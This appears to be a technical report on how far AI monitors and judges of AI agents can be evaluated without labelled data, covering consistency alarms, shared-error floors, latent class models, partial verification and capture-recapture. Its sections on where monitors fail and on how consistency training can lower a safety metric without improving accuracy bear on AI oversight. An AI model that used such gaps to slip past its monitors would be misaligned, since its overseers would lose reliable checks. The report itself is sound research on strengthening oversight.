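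*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pretrained models and reports predictions within a few percentage points of actual accuracy, including for question answering. A company could try it by checking its monitors on simple code changes and using the monitors' agreement to predict their accuracy on complex ones. But researchers can confirm the pattern only on data that people can label, so its success there is weak evidence that it holds for changes nobody can review.

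### Ranking and combining with AI judges

Recent label-free results for language models are strongest for ranking the models. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of AI judges to rank 13 models on science questions and reasoning. It gives more weight to items that separate the models and to judges that agree with the panel. Its rank correlation with the true order was 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.88 for a plain average of the judges' scores. Adding a judge that answered at random lowered the plain average's correlation to 0.85, but the weighted method gave that judge no weight and stayed at 0.95.

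The 13 models ranged from GPT-4o to the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, so many of the differences between them were large. Rewarding agreement with the panel would also penalise a judge that was right when the others made the same error.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate the models' quality and the judges' reliability together from the judges' choices between pairs of answers. Their rankings matched human preferences better than rankings that treated all judges equally. They warn that if a method combines verdicts wrongly, more data can make its results "more confidently wrong".

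Joint verdicts have improved less. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, a jury of six judges only matched the best single judge. Matching the best judge is still useful to a company that doesn't know which one it is, but in Kohli's tests the panel usually did worse than its best member.

The same benchmark shows why agreement is a poor basis for estimating error rates. The judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when they had the correct answer and on 92.6% when they didn't, so a method that treated agreement as accuracy would have rated them higher when they had less information. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the higher figure to the prompt, which led the judges to use a narrower range of verdicts.

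### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A company could accept the verdicts that Dawid and Skene's model is sure of and send the rest to people. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tested this on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 judges. It also tested a new score, called SCUR, which combines three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole is undecided.
- A judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict.
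- The judges' preferences change when the two answers swap places or the instructions change.

The third sign was available for only three of the benchmarks. The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong, first for all test items and then for the half that each method rated safest.

| Benchmark | All items | Safest half, Dawid and Skene | Safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
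| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

Another measure is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong verdict as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% for guessing. Dawid and Skene's model averaged 65%, with a range of 55% to 73%. Averaging the judges' own probabilities gave 67%, and SCUR reached 70%. The results for LLMEval² are uncertain because each test used only 40 items.

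SCUR also did best on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one example from Chatbot Arena, the judges were unanimous and wrong, but their preferences were extremely sensitive to the order of the answers, so the item got a risk score of 0.967. Swapping the answers provides information that the original votes don't contain, but it would not expose a shared error that stays the same in either order.

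SCUR's risk scores only rank items, so a score of 0.967 doesn't mean that the verdict has a 96.7% chance of being wrong. A company would still need labels to learn how many errors remain in the safest half. The probabilities from Dawid and Skene's model look like error rates, but they can be far off, as they were in Gun's study of debt covenants.

Another approach runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the wording is under that model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that this detects errors even when the two models are the same size, provided they come from different families. But for one pair whose accuracy on trivia questions differed by only one percentage point, the signal rated a wrong answer more suspicious than a right one only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The method needs a second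 model that has more knowledge than the first, and such a model may not exist for the most capable agents.

### Stating a rate for AI judges

Label-free estimates of a rate can be accurate when the judge separates good items from bad ones well. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* fits a latent class model to repeated verdicts from the same judge. When J was about 0.62 or 0.91, the estimated base rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the rate in the human labels. When J was about 0.16, the model ranked a randomly chosen positive item above a negative one only 65% of the time. These values of J were calculated from the human labels, so a company without labels would first have to estimate whether its judge's J was high or low.

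*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) calculates a range of possible base rates, rather than a single figure, when the judges' errors may be dependent. The calculation uses limits on the judges' error rates that have to come from outside validation.

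## What can be proved without assuming independence?

The label-free estimates so far depend on assumptions about how monitors' errors are related, and the verdicts alone can't confirm those assumptions. A few conclusions hold without them. If every item has a correct verdict, then whenever two monitors give opposite verdicts on an item, one of them is wrong. The company's monitors A and B disagreed on 9 of the 220 changes, so they made at least nine mistakes between them, and at least one of the two made five or more.

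Agreement proves nothing comparable, because A and B could both be right or both be wrong on all 211 changes where they agree. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build alarms for faulty monitors.

### Alarms from logical consistency

To use the alarms, the company sets a standard, such as being right on more than half of the bad items and more than half of the good ones. The method then checks whether there is a possible answer key under which every monitor meets that standard. If there is none, at least one monitor has fallen short. The alarms don't estimate error rates.

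Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, describe the version for yes-or-no verdicts. It works like this:

1. Assume some number of bad items, without saying which ones they are.
2. Work out which scores each monitor could have. Its correct flags can't outnumber its flags or the bad items, and all its other flags must be false alarms on good items.
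3. Check whether all the monitors could meet the standard.
4. Repeat this for every possible number of bad items, and sound the alarm only if the standard is out of reach each time.

Suppose that one monitor flags 60 of 100 items and another flags 20, and that the standard is 50% accuracy on both bad and good items. If 60 items are bad, the second monitor catches at most a third of them and fails the standard. But if 30 are bad, the first monitor could have caught them all and wrongly flagged 30 of the 70 good ones, for a specificity of 57%. The second could have caught 20 of the 30 without flagging any good ones. Both monitors would then meet the standard, so the alarm does not go off.

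A standard above 60% would set it off. The first monitor passed 40 items, so it can have at most 40 correct passes, and the second can have at most 20 correct flags. Together these cover at most 60 of the 100 items, whatever the correct answers are. In general, two yes-or-no monitors can't both meet a standard higher than 1 minus the difference between their flag rates.

Outside knowledge can make the alarm more sensitive. If the company knew that at most 25 of the 100 items were bad, the first monitor's specificity could be no higher than 53%. The company would also know which monitor was at fault.

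Two monitors can flag the same number of items but choose different ones, so comparing totals can miss their errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives an example in which two judges each declare ten wins for the same model and ten ties, but never give the same verdict on an item. Their totals are compatible with both being perfect, but at most one of them is right on each item, so they can't both be right more than half the time. A stricter version of the alarm detects this by also counting how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

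For the company's monitors A and B, those counts allow both to have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 97.6%. A 98% standard would therefore set off the alarm, but a 97% standard would not. In the second scenario from the start of this report, which has the same verdicts, A catches only 42% of the bad changes and B only 38%.

### Twenty-five comparisons

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors each decided whether the first or second chatbot answer was better, or whether the two were tied.

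| | GPT-4: first | GPT-4: second | GPT-4: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors: first | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Authors: second | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Authors: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |

The answer key could contain the three verdicts in 351 combinations. One combination is 8 wins for the first answer, 9 for the second and 8 ties. GPT-4 declared only three ties, so it could be right on at most three of those eight and would fail a 50% standard. The alarm sounds only if at least one judge fails in each of the 351 cases.

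An alarm set at 50% can't sound for these judges, so Corrada-Emmanuel's claim that any standard above 46% sets it off puts the threshold too low. If GPT-4's verdicts are the answer key, GPT-4 is right every time, and the authors are right on 3 of 4 wins for the first answer, 10 of 18 wins for the second and all 3 ties, so every score is above 50%.

The correct limit is two thirds. A key with 6 wins for the first answer, 15 for the second and 4 ties allows both judges to score at least that much on every verdict. A 70% standard is impossible because of how rarely the judges gave certain verdicts:

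- GPT-4 chose the first answer four times, so the key could contain at most 5 such wins.
- The authors chose the second answer ten times, so it could contain at most 14 of those.
- GPT-4 declared three ties, so it could contain at most 4 ties.

That makes 23 items at most, two short of the 25 that the judges compared.

This correction makes the alarm much less impressive. Measured against the majority view of human experts, the authors were right on only 25% of the wins for the first answer, and GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties. An alarm set at 50% would not have gone off, even though both judges failed that standard.

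### What the alarm leaves open

An alarm proves that at least one monitor failed to meet the standard on these items. It usually can't show which monitor failed, because different monitors fail under different answer keys. The alarm also can't test a single verdict, such as ties, on its own, because some combinations always leave the scores for that verdict unrestricted. The standard therefore has to cover all the verdicts together.

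The test itself may also be at fault. The alarm proves only that at least one monitor would fail the standard under any answer key, which could be because the items have no single correct verdict. If someone supplies an answer key, the company can treat it as another monitor, but an alarm won't show whether the key or the original monitors are wrong.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same logic to human experts. Experts who rated MT-Bench agreed on about 80% of comparisons. If two experts disagree on 20% of items, their average error rate is at least 10%. Researchers who build an answer key from experts' opinions could report the highest accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow.

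Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm can't detect monitors that all fail in the same way, so its silence is no evidence that the monitors are good. They recommend panels large enough that a few failures are more likely than a failure of every member. Shared errors make this less reassuring, since all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of sentence pairs.

### How much can two monitors' mistakes overlap?

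Finding mistakes that monitors share requires more than one verdict per item from each monitor. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies this problem with models that judge whether claims are true. It defines false agreement as the share of false claims that two models both accept.

Write p(A) and p(B) for the shares of false claims that models A and B accept, and r for the correlation between their errors on those claims. False agreement, FA, is then

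FA = p(A) p(B) + r √(p(A)(1 − p(A)) × p(B)(1 − p(B)))

The formula follows from scoring each model 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The average product of the two scores is FA, so their covariance is FA − p(A) p(B). A score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and solving for FA gives the formula. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

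If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, independent errors give a false agreement of 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 2.5%. Even without knowing the correlation, we can limit the overlap with the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p(A), p(B))

The upper bound holds because two models can't share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes. In this example the bound is 5%, ten times the figure for independent errors. The lower bound matters only for very inaccurate models. If one model accepts 60% of false claims and the other accepts 70%, at least 30% of false claims must be accepted by both.

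These bounds assume nothing about independence, but they do require the two error rates. A company without labels doesn't have them.

### A minimum that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two claims, exactly one of which is true. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we know this without checking which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

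Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. The other four shared mistakes include what Gorbett and colleagues call a flip, where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. A flip is consistent, so it looks the same as a correct answer.

No method can prove a higher minimum from these verdicts without further assumptions. The proof considers what could have happened on a single pair:

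- If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake whichever claim is false.
- If they have exactly one accepted claim in common, they share a mistake if that claim is false and don't if it is true. The verdicts are the same in either case.
- If they have no accepted claim in common, they can't have accepted the same false one.

Any combination of these possibilities across the pairs could be true. The lowest possible false agreement therefore counts only the pairs of the first type, while the highest also counts every pair of the second type. If 84 of the 100 pairs were of the second type, the verdicts would be compatible with any false agreement from 6% to 90%.

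The same argument shows why the company can't detect shared flips from the verdicts alone. If both models accept only the true claim in a pair, swapping which claim is true makes both models wrong without changing any of their verdicts. More verdicts from the same models wouldn't help unless the company had some reason to believe that a particular claim was true.

### How much did the floor reveal?

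Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They measured the floor on four data sets: short factual statements, questions about a passage, pairs of texts where one may imply the other, and opinions in film reviews.

They also compared two ways of getting a verdict from a model. One used the probability the model gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other used a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to predict the truth from the model's internal activations. The probes here are "mass-mean" probes, which compare a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor certified.

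| Source of the verdict | Facts | Passages | Implication | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text output | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text output, adjusted for yes-bias | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probe trained on one claim per pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Probe trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The first row looks better than it should because many of the models were biased towards "Yes" and therefore often accepted both claims. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this by raising the threshold until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

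The last row shows a more serious weakness. Training a probe on both claims of a pair encourages consistent answers. With this training, the floor certified only 5% of the false agreement on the passage questions, and both probes had flipped the pair in 73% of that agreement. A low floor can mean that monitors share few mistakes or that they make the same mistakes consistently. A company that trains its monitors to answer consistently could therefore lower the floor without making them more accurate.

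We can also bound how often a claim is false when two models both accept it. For the adjusted text outputs, this rate was typically 8% to 37% on the three harder data sets, and the proven minimum was 2% to 11%. The proven maximum was far too loose to be useful. For the unadjusted text outputs, it was typically 71% to 94%, while the actual rate of false agreement was 2% to 33%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared the floor with a maximum estimated from Dawid and Skene's independence model. They fitted the independence model to the models' verdicts and took the lower of each pair's two estimated error rates as the maximum. By the Fréchet bounds, false agreement can't exceed this maximum if the estimated error rates are right. Measured false agreement exceeded it for 51 of 78 pairs of text outputs on the film reviews, and for 132 of 379 across all four data sets. In each of those cases, the independence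 model must have underestimated at least one model's error rate. They report how often this happened but not by how much. Where measured false agreement stayed below the maximum, the estimated error rates could still have been wrong.

### Accuracy mattered more than family

In the main comparison, which added a data set of common misconceptions, probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The formula shows that this was because the probes were more accurate. The part that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had labelled training data and the text outputs did not.

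On average, disagreement with a second probe exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's mistakes, because the second probe made the rest of them too.

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but had little effect on false agreement. The table also includes "logistic" probes, which use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

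| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

This is partly because two families contributed only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one percentage point for mass-mean probes and not at all for logistic ones. Among models of similar size, they found no reliable benefit from mixing families.

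The formula makes the small effect less surprising. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 8.0%.

Choosing the least correlated pair can even be harmful. On the factual statements, that pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its members were less accurate. False agreement rates ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a company would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing its members' families.

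### Which agreed claims are wrong?

The floor gives a minimum number of shared mistakes but doesn't identify most of them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish correct agreements from false ones using both models' activations. With mass-mean probes, it scored a randomly chosen false agreement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 82% of the time. Activations from one model alone worked just as well, so the signal did not depend on comparing the two models.

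Training this detector requires labels from the same kind of data. On data sets it was not trained on, the figure fell to about 64%, and for some pairs the detector did worse than chance. A simpler score, based on how close the less certain probe was to its decision threshold, needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It reached 71% with mass-mean probes and 77% with logistic ones. When reviewers checked the 10% of agreed claims with the most suspicious scores, about 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. Like SCUR, this score is useful for choosing items to review but not for counting the mistakes that remain.

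A company could easily apply the floor to AI monitors by asking each one whether a code change preserves a program's behaviour and, separately, whether it alters that behaviour. If two monitors answered yes to both questions about the same change, both would be wrong on the same question. But the questions must be exact opposites. If the first covered only documented behaviour and the second covered all behaviour, both answers could be right, and the floor would include an error that neither monitor made.

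Gorbett and colleagues tested models on fixed claims and turned off step-by-step reasoning. Monitors that reason before they answer might contradict themselves less often, which would lower the floor whether or not they shared fewer mistakes. The study also didn't include claims written by the models themselves, and errors on those could be more strongly correlated.

### Asking a monitor to prove its competence

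de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, takes a different approach, in which a monitor has to pass a series of challenges. The "No-Data Algorithm" adapts an idea from cryptography, where one party convinces another that it knows something by answering questions it can't predict.

The algorithm needs a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and assumes that some rule turns the answers into the correct verdict. For example, a chatbot's reply might be acceptable only if it meets every criterion. For each item, the procedure is as follows:

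1. The evaluator gives a verdict and produces another item that it presents as similar, meaning that it satisfies the same criteria for the same reasons.
2. A verifier randomly chooses one of two checks. One looks for matching parts in the two items that satisfy or fail each criterion. The other compares the complete lists of answers to the rubric.
3. The two repeat this for several rounds, and the evaluator succeeds on the item only if it passes every time.

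The measure of trust is the share of items on which the evaluator succeeds. When the evaluator fails, the algorithm reverses its verdict with a probability that the user sets.

de Wynter's proof concludes that an evaluator without the necessary knowledge passes r rounds with a probability of at most (1/4)^r, or 1.6% for three rounds. This appears too optimistic. An evaluator that has prepared for one of two equally likely checks passes whenever that check comes up, which is at least half the time. Over three rounds, that gives it a 12.5% chance or better. More rounds would solve this problem, but they can't solve a larger one: neither check tests whether the verdict is right. Both compare how the two items score on the rubric.

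In one experiment, a decision tree (a simple classifier) and OpenAI's o3-mini judged 498 strings of zeros and ones under a rubric they had learned and another 498 under one they had not.

| Evaluator | Rubric | Accuracy | Items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Learned | 62.2% | 100% |
| o3-mini | Learned | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| Decision tree | Not learned | 54.2% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini | Not learned | 60.6% | 28.0% |

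Success rates were much lower under the unfamiliar rubric, so the algorithm did detect when an evaluator was applying the wrong criteria. But a company that chose an evaluator by its success rate under the familiar rubric would have picked the worse one. The decision tree passed every challenge even though it was wrong on more than a third of the items, while o3-mini, which was almost always right, passed fewer.

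The theorem connecting challenges to accuracy avoids this problem by assuming that the items an evaluator labels incorrectly are exactly those for which it lacks the knowledge to pass the challenge. The decision tree violates this assumption, and so would any monitor that can match items to a rubric but draws the wrong conclusion.

de Wynter also tested the algorithm on chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. Four native speakers annotated 1,015 prompts and replies. GPT-4.1 served as both evaluator and verifier, with different prompts. With the right rubric, it passed the challenges on 86% to 88% of the test items, while its verdicts matched the annotators' on 76%. With a rubric for a different task, the pass rate fell to about 1%. A small Qwen model with no known proficiency in Frisian passed on about 35% of items under the right rubric.

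These results are encouraging for detecting a monitor that doesn't understand its task, but the test still depended on labels, because de Wynter used about half of the annotated data to choose prompts that worked well. The same model also produced the answers and checked them, so a misunderstanding of Frisian could affect both in the same way. The proof doesn't cover a verifier that makes mistakes.

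de Wynter says plainly that the result is only as good as the rubric, and that with a substitute rubric the guarantee applies to the substitute. The verifier must also be able to apply every criterion correctly. If a code change is good only when it meets all the criteria, a verifier with that ability could work out the correct verdict itself, and the company wouldn't need to ask the evaluator.

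## How much do a few verified answers add?

Alarms and consistency floors can prove only minimums, because very different answer keys fit the same verdicts. Checking a few well-chosen items can rule out many of those keys. In the company's spreadsheet, monitors A and B both passed 171 changes, of which either 6 or 60 were bad. If an engineer examined 30 of the 171 at random, we would expect about one bad change if the total were 6, and ten or eleven if it were 60.

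### Labels in place of assumptions

With enough labels, the company needs no statistical model. It can check a random sample of items from each pattern of verdicts, estimate the share of bad items in each pattern, and multiply that share by the number of items in the pattern. The totals give the base rate and every monitor's error rates, however the monitors' errors are related. But three monitors can produce 8 patterns and ten can produce 1,024, so as monitors are added, there are soon too few labels for each pattern.

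Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, therefore combine a verified sample with a latent class model. In Dawid and Skene's algorithm, this would mean fixing each verified item's probability at 0 or 1 and updating the others each round as before. They found it easier to choose between dependence models with some items verified than with verdicts alone. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, verifying even a small percentage of items also makes the estimated error rates insensitive to that choice.

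The earlier example of four monitors shows why a few labels are so effective. Two models fitted the verdicts equally well, one in which A and B shared errors and one in which C and D did. But among the items that A and B flag and C and D pass, 21% are bad under the first model and 88% under the second. A reviewer who checks ten of these items should find about two bad ones if the first model is right and about nine if the second is.

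A small share of labels may not be enough when failures are rare. If a company verifies 2% of 10,000 items and the base rate is 1%, the sample will contain about two bad items. Koukounari and colleagues note that Albert and Dodd's simulations gave all six tests the same sensitivity and specificity. Koukounari and colleagues varied both in their own simulations and concluded that partial verification is necessary at low base rates, where latent class models fit poorly. The coding error that Cerullo and colleagues found weakens part of this evidence.

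### Which items should people check?

Albert and Dodd considered choosing the verified items completely at random and choosing them with a probability that depends on the test results. A company can therefore check flagged items more often than passed ones, as long as it corrects for this. It can't correct for a selection that depends on the truth in a way the test results don't capture. If the verified bad changes are the ones that customers complained about, they are probably more obvious than the rest, and the monitors' sensitivity estimated from them will be too high.

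Medical researchers call the general problem partial verification, and according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. In the first scenario for the company's 220 changes, suppose engineers check all 49 changes that at least one monitor flagged and a random third of the 171 that both passed. They find 45 bad changes in the flagged group and, on average, 2 in the other. Monitor A flagged 44 of these 47, which suggests a sensitivity of 94%. But each bad change found in the sampled third represents three, so the 2 count as 6, and the correct estimate is 44 out of 51, or 86%.

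This correction is unstable because it multiplies a very small count. If the engineers found no bad changes in the sampled third, A's estimated sensitivity would be 98%, but if they found four, it would be 77%. Cronin and Vickers (2008) showed the same problem in medical screening, where tests are supposed to miss few cases. In one simulated data set, they varied the number of sick people with a negative result from 0 to 4. The corrected accuracy ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

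### Correcting the flag rate

Once a company knows a monitor's error rates, it can correct the share of items that the monitor flags. The flag rate f is the false-alarm rate plus π times J, so

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen correction adjusts the raw share of positive tests for the test's sensitivity and specificity. It comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the raw share a bad estimate of prevalence. If a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 24% of items, the corrected base rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 20%.

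*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to AI judges. In its main example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time therefore scores 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. These raw scores understate the difference between the two models by 16 percentage points.

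The corrected figure also needs a wider confidence interval, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the monitor judges n items, and people have verified b bad items and g good ones, the variance of the corrected base rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + π² Se(1 − Se)/b + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/g] / J²

More verdicts from the monitor shrink only the first term. Dividing by J² greatly increases the variance when the monitor is weak, since a J of 0.1 multiplies it by 100. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on this formula, with small adjustments, contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals that treated the judge's verdicts as correct almost never contained it, except at a few accuracy levels.

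A company with 200 labels could also ignore the monitor and estimate the base rate from the share of bad items among those 200. Another option is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. In its simplest form, it starts with the monitor's flag rate on the whole batch, adds the share of bad items in the verified sample, and subtracts the monitor's flag rate on that sample. A refined version gives the monitor's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

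The table compares these methods for the monitor above, with 10,000 verdicts and 200 randomly chosen items that people have verified.

| Method | Average estimate of the base rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's raw flag rate | 24% | 0.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 20% | 6.5 |
| 200 labels alone | 20% | 5.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined version | 20% | 4.2 |

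The raw flag rate has the narrowest margin of error, but it is the only wrong estimate. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than the labels alone, so using the 10,000 verdicts this way makes the estimate worse.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than the labels alone. If a monitor's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even when half of the items are bad. If both are 90%, the correction does better at base rates between 17% and 83%. At a base rate of 1%, both must be slightly above 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

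The correction also has the advantage that the verified sample can come from a different batch. Suppose half of the items in an old verified batch were bad, while 20% of the new ones are. The old labels alone would give an estimate of 50%, and the simplest form of prediction-powered inference would give 29%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 20% if the monitor's error rates are the same in both batches. As with Hui and Walter's two groups, that condition often fails when the difficulty of the items changes.

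*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes two further difficulties. If the content with the widest reach is also the hardest to judge, error rates from a convenient test set will give the wrong correction. When violations are rare, the corrected base rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. For example, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 1.9% of items if 1% are bad. Estimating the false-alarm rate at 0.5% would give a corrected base rate of 1.6%, and estimating it at 1.5% would give 0.4%. Errors of that size are normal with 400 verified good items, so a company with violations this rare needs thousands of them.

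### At most twice the labels

In the table above, prediction-powered inference made 200 labels about as useful as 350. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better without looking inside the items. The most that an unlimited number of verdicts can do is multiply the value of each label by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the monitor's verdicts and the truth. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the monitor's verdicts are right no more often than the agent's answers are. A monitor that is no better than the agent it checks can therefore at most halve the number of labels the company needs.

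For example, if an agent gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, a monitor that is no more accurate makes at least 100 mistakes. If it catches 70 of the bad answers, it misses 30, so at least 70 of its mistakes must be false alarms. However many bad answers it catches, at least half of its flags are wrong. In the best case, it catches all 100 bad answers and wrongly flags 100 good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, so each label counts as 1.8 labels. The multiplier approaches 2 only as bad answers become very rare.

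A monitor's verdicts can agree closely with the truth and still add no information. A monitor that passed all 1,000 answers without reading them would also be right 90% of the time, and one that flagged a few answers at random would be just as uninformative.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the multiplier for models of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier was below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised it, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

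The limit of 2 does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a monitor makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit is 4. Checking a proof or running a program can be far easier than writing one, so some monitors may save many labels. Dorner and colleagues also assume that people verify items uniformly at random. Dividing the items into groups and sampling from each can do somewhat better, although in their experiments this rarely more than doubled the value of a label either.

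Newer models show the same difference between agreement and usefulness. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. Only 6 of the 56 pairs would have needed fewer labels than a direct check of random answers. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama-3.1-8B, each label was worth 1.45 labels in a direct check. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but each label was worth only 0.25. GPT-5.5 had answered 81% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test with images, no pair saved labels.

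### When people check only the flags

Many companies check only the items that a monitor flags, which reveals the false alarms but not the misses. With two monitors, however, the overlap between their confirmed flags gives an estimate of how many items both missed.

Suppose A and B each flag 100 items, 80 of them in common, and engineers confirm that all of the flagged items are bad. B caught 80 of the 100 bad items that A found. If the monitors are conditionally independent, B also catches 80% of all bad items. B flagged 100 items, so there must be 100 / 0.8, or 125, bad items. The engineers have seen 120 of them, which leaves 5 that neither monitor flagged. In general,

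bad items = A's confirmed flags × B's confirmed flags / confirmed flags in common

Before anyone had checked anything, these same counts fit two explanations. Confirming the flags rules out the one in which the monitors only raise false alarms.

Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked. *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* (Walter, 1999) discusses the medical version, in which only people who test positive on at least one of two tests get a definitive diagnosis. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

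Confirming the flags matters because false alarms inflate the estimate. Takamatsu and colleagues used a text search to count how often the files of a large computer-checked proof refer to one another, and compared the results with a complete index. Only 82% of the search's matches were correct, and the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

Shared misses have the opposite effect. The same counts, 100 flags from each monitor with 80 in common, could come from 200 bad items of which each monitor catches only half. Independent monitors would have 50 flags in common, but these have 80 because they catch the same easy items. The estimate is still 125, which is 75 too low.

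When two monitors' misses are moderately correlated, the estimate can leave out most of the bad items that both miss. Suppose there are 125 bad items, each monitor catches 80% of them, and the correlation between their misses is 0.39, the average correlation between errors in Kohli's panel. Together the monitors find about 112 bad items, and the estimated total is about 114. The company would conclude that about two remain undetected, when the true number is about 13.

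### A test on incomplete agent logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a related problem, with incomplete logs in place of monitors and an agent's actions in place of bad items. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro shut down and restarted the software that delivers log records. Two logs recorded actions as they happened, and a third source, the system's final state, showed any changes the agents had not later undone or overwritten. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three.

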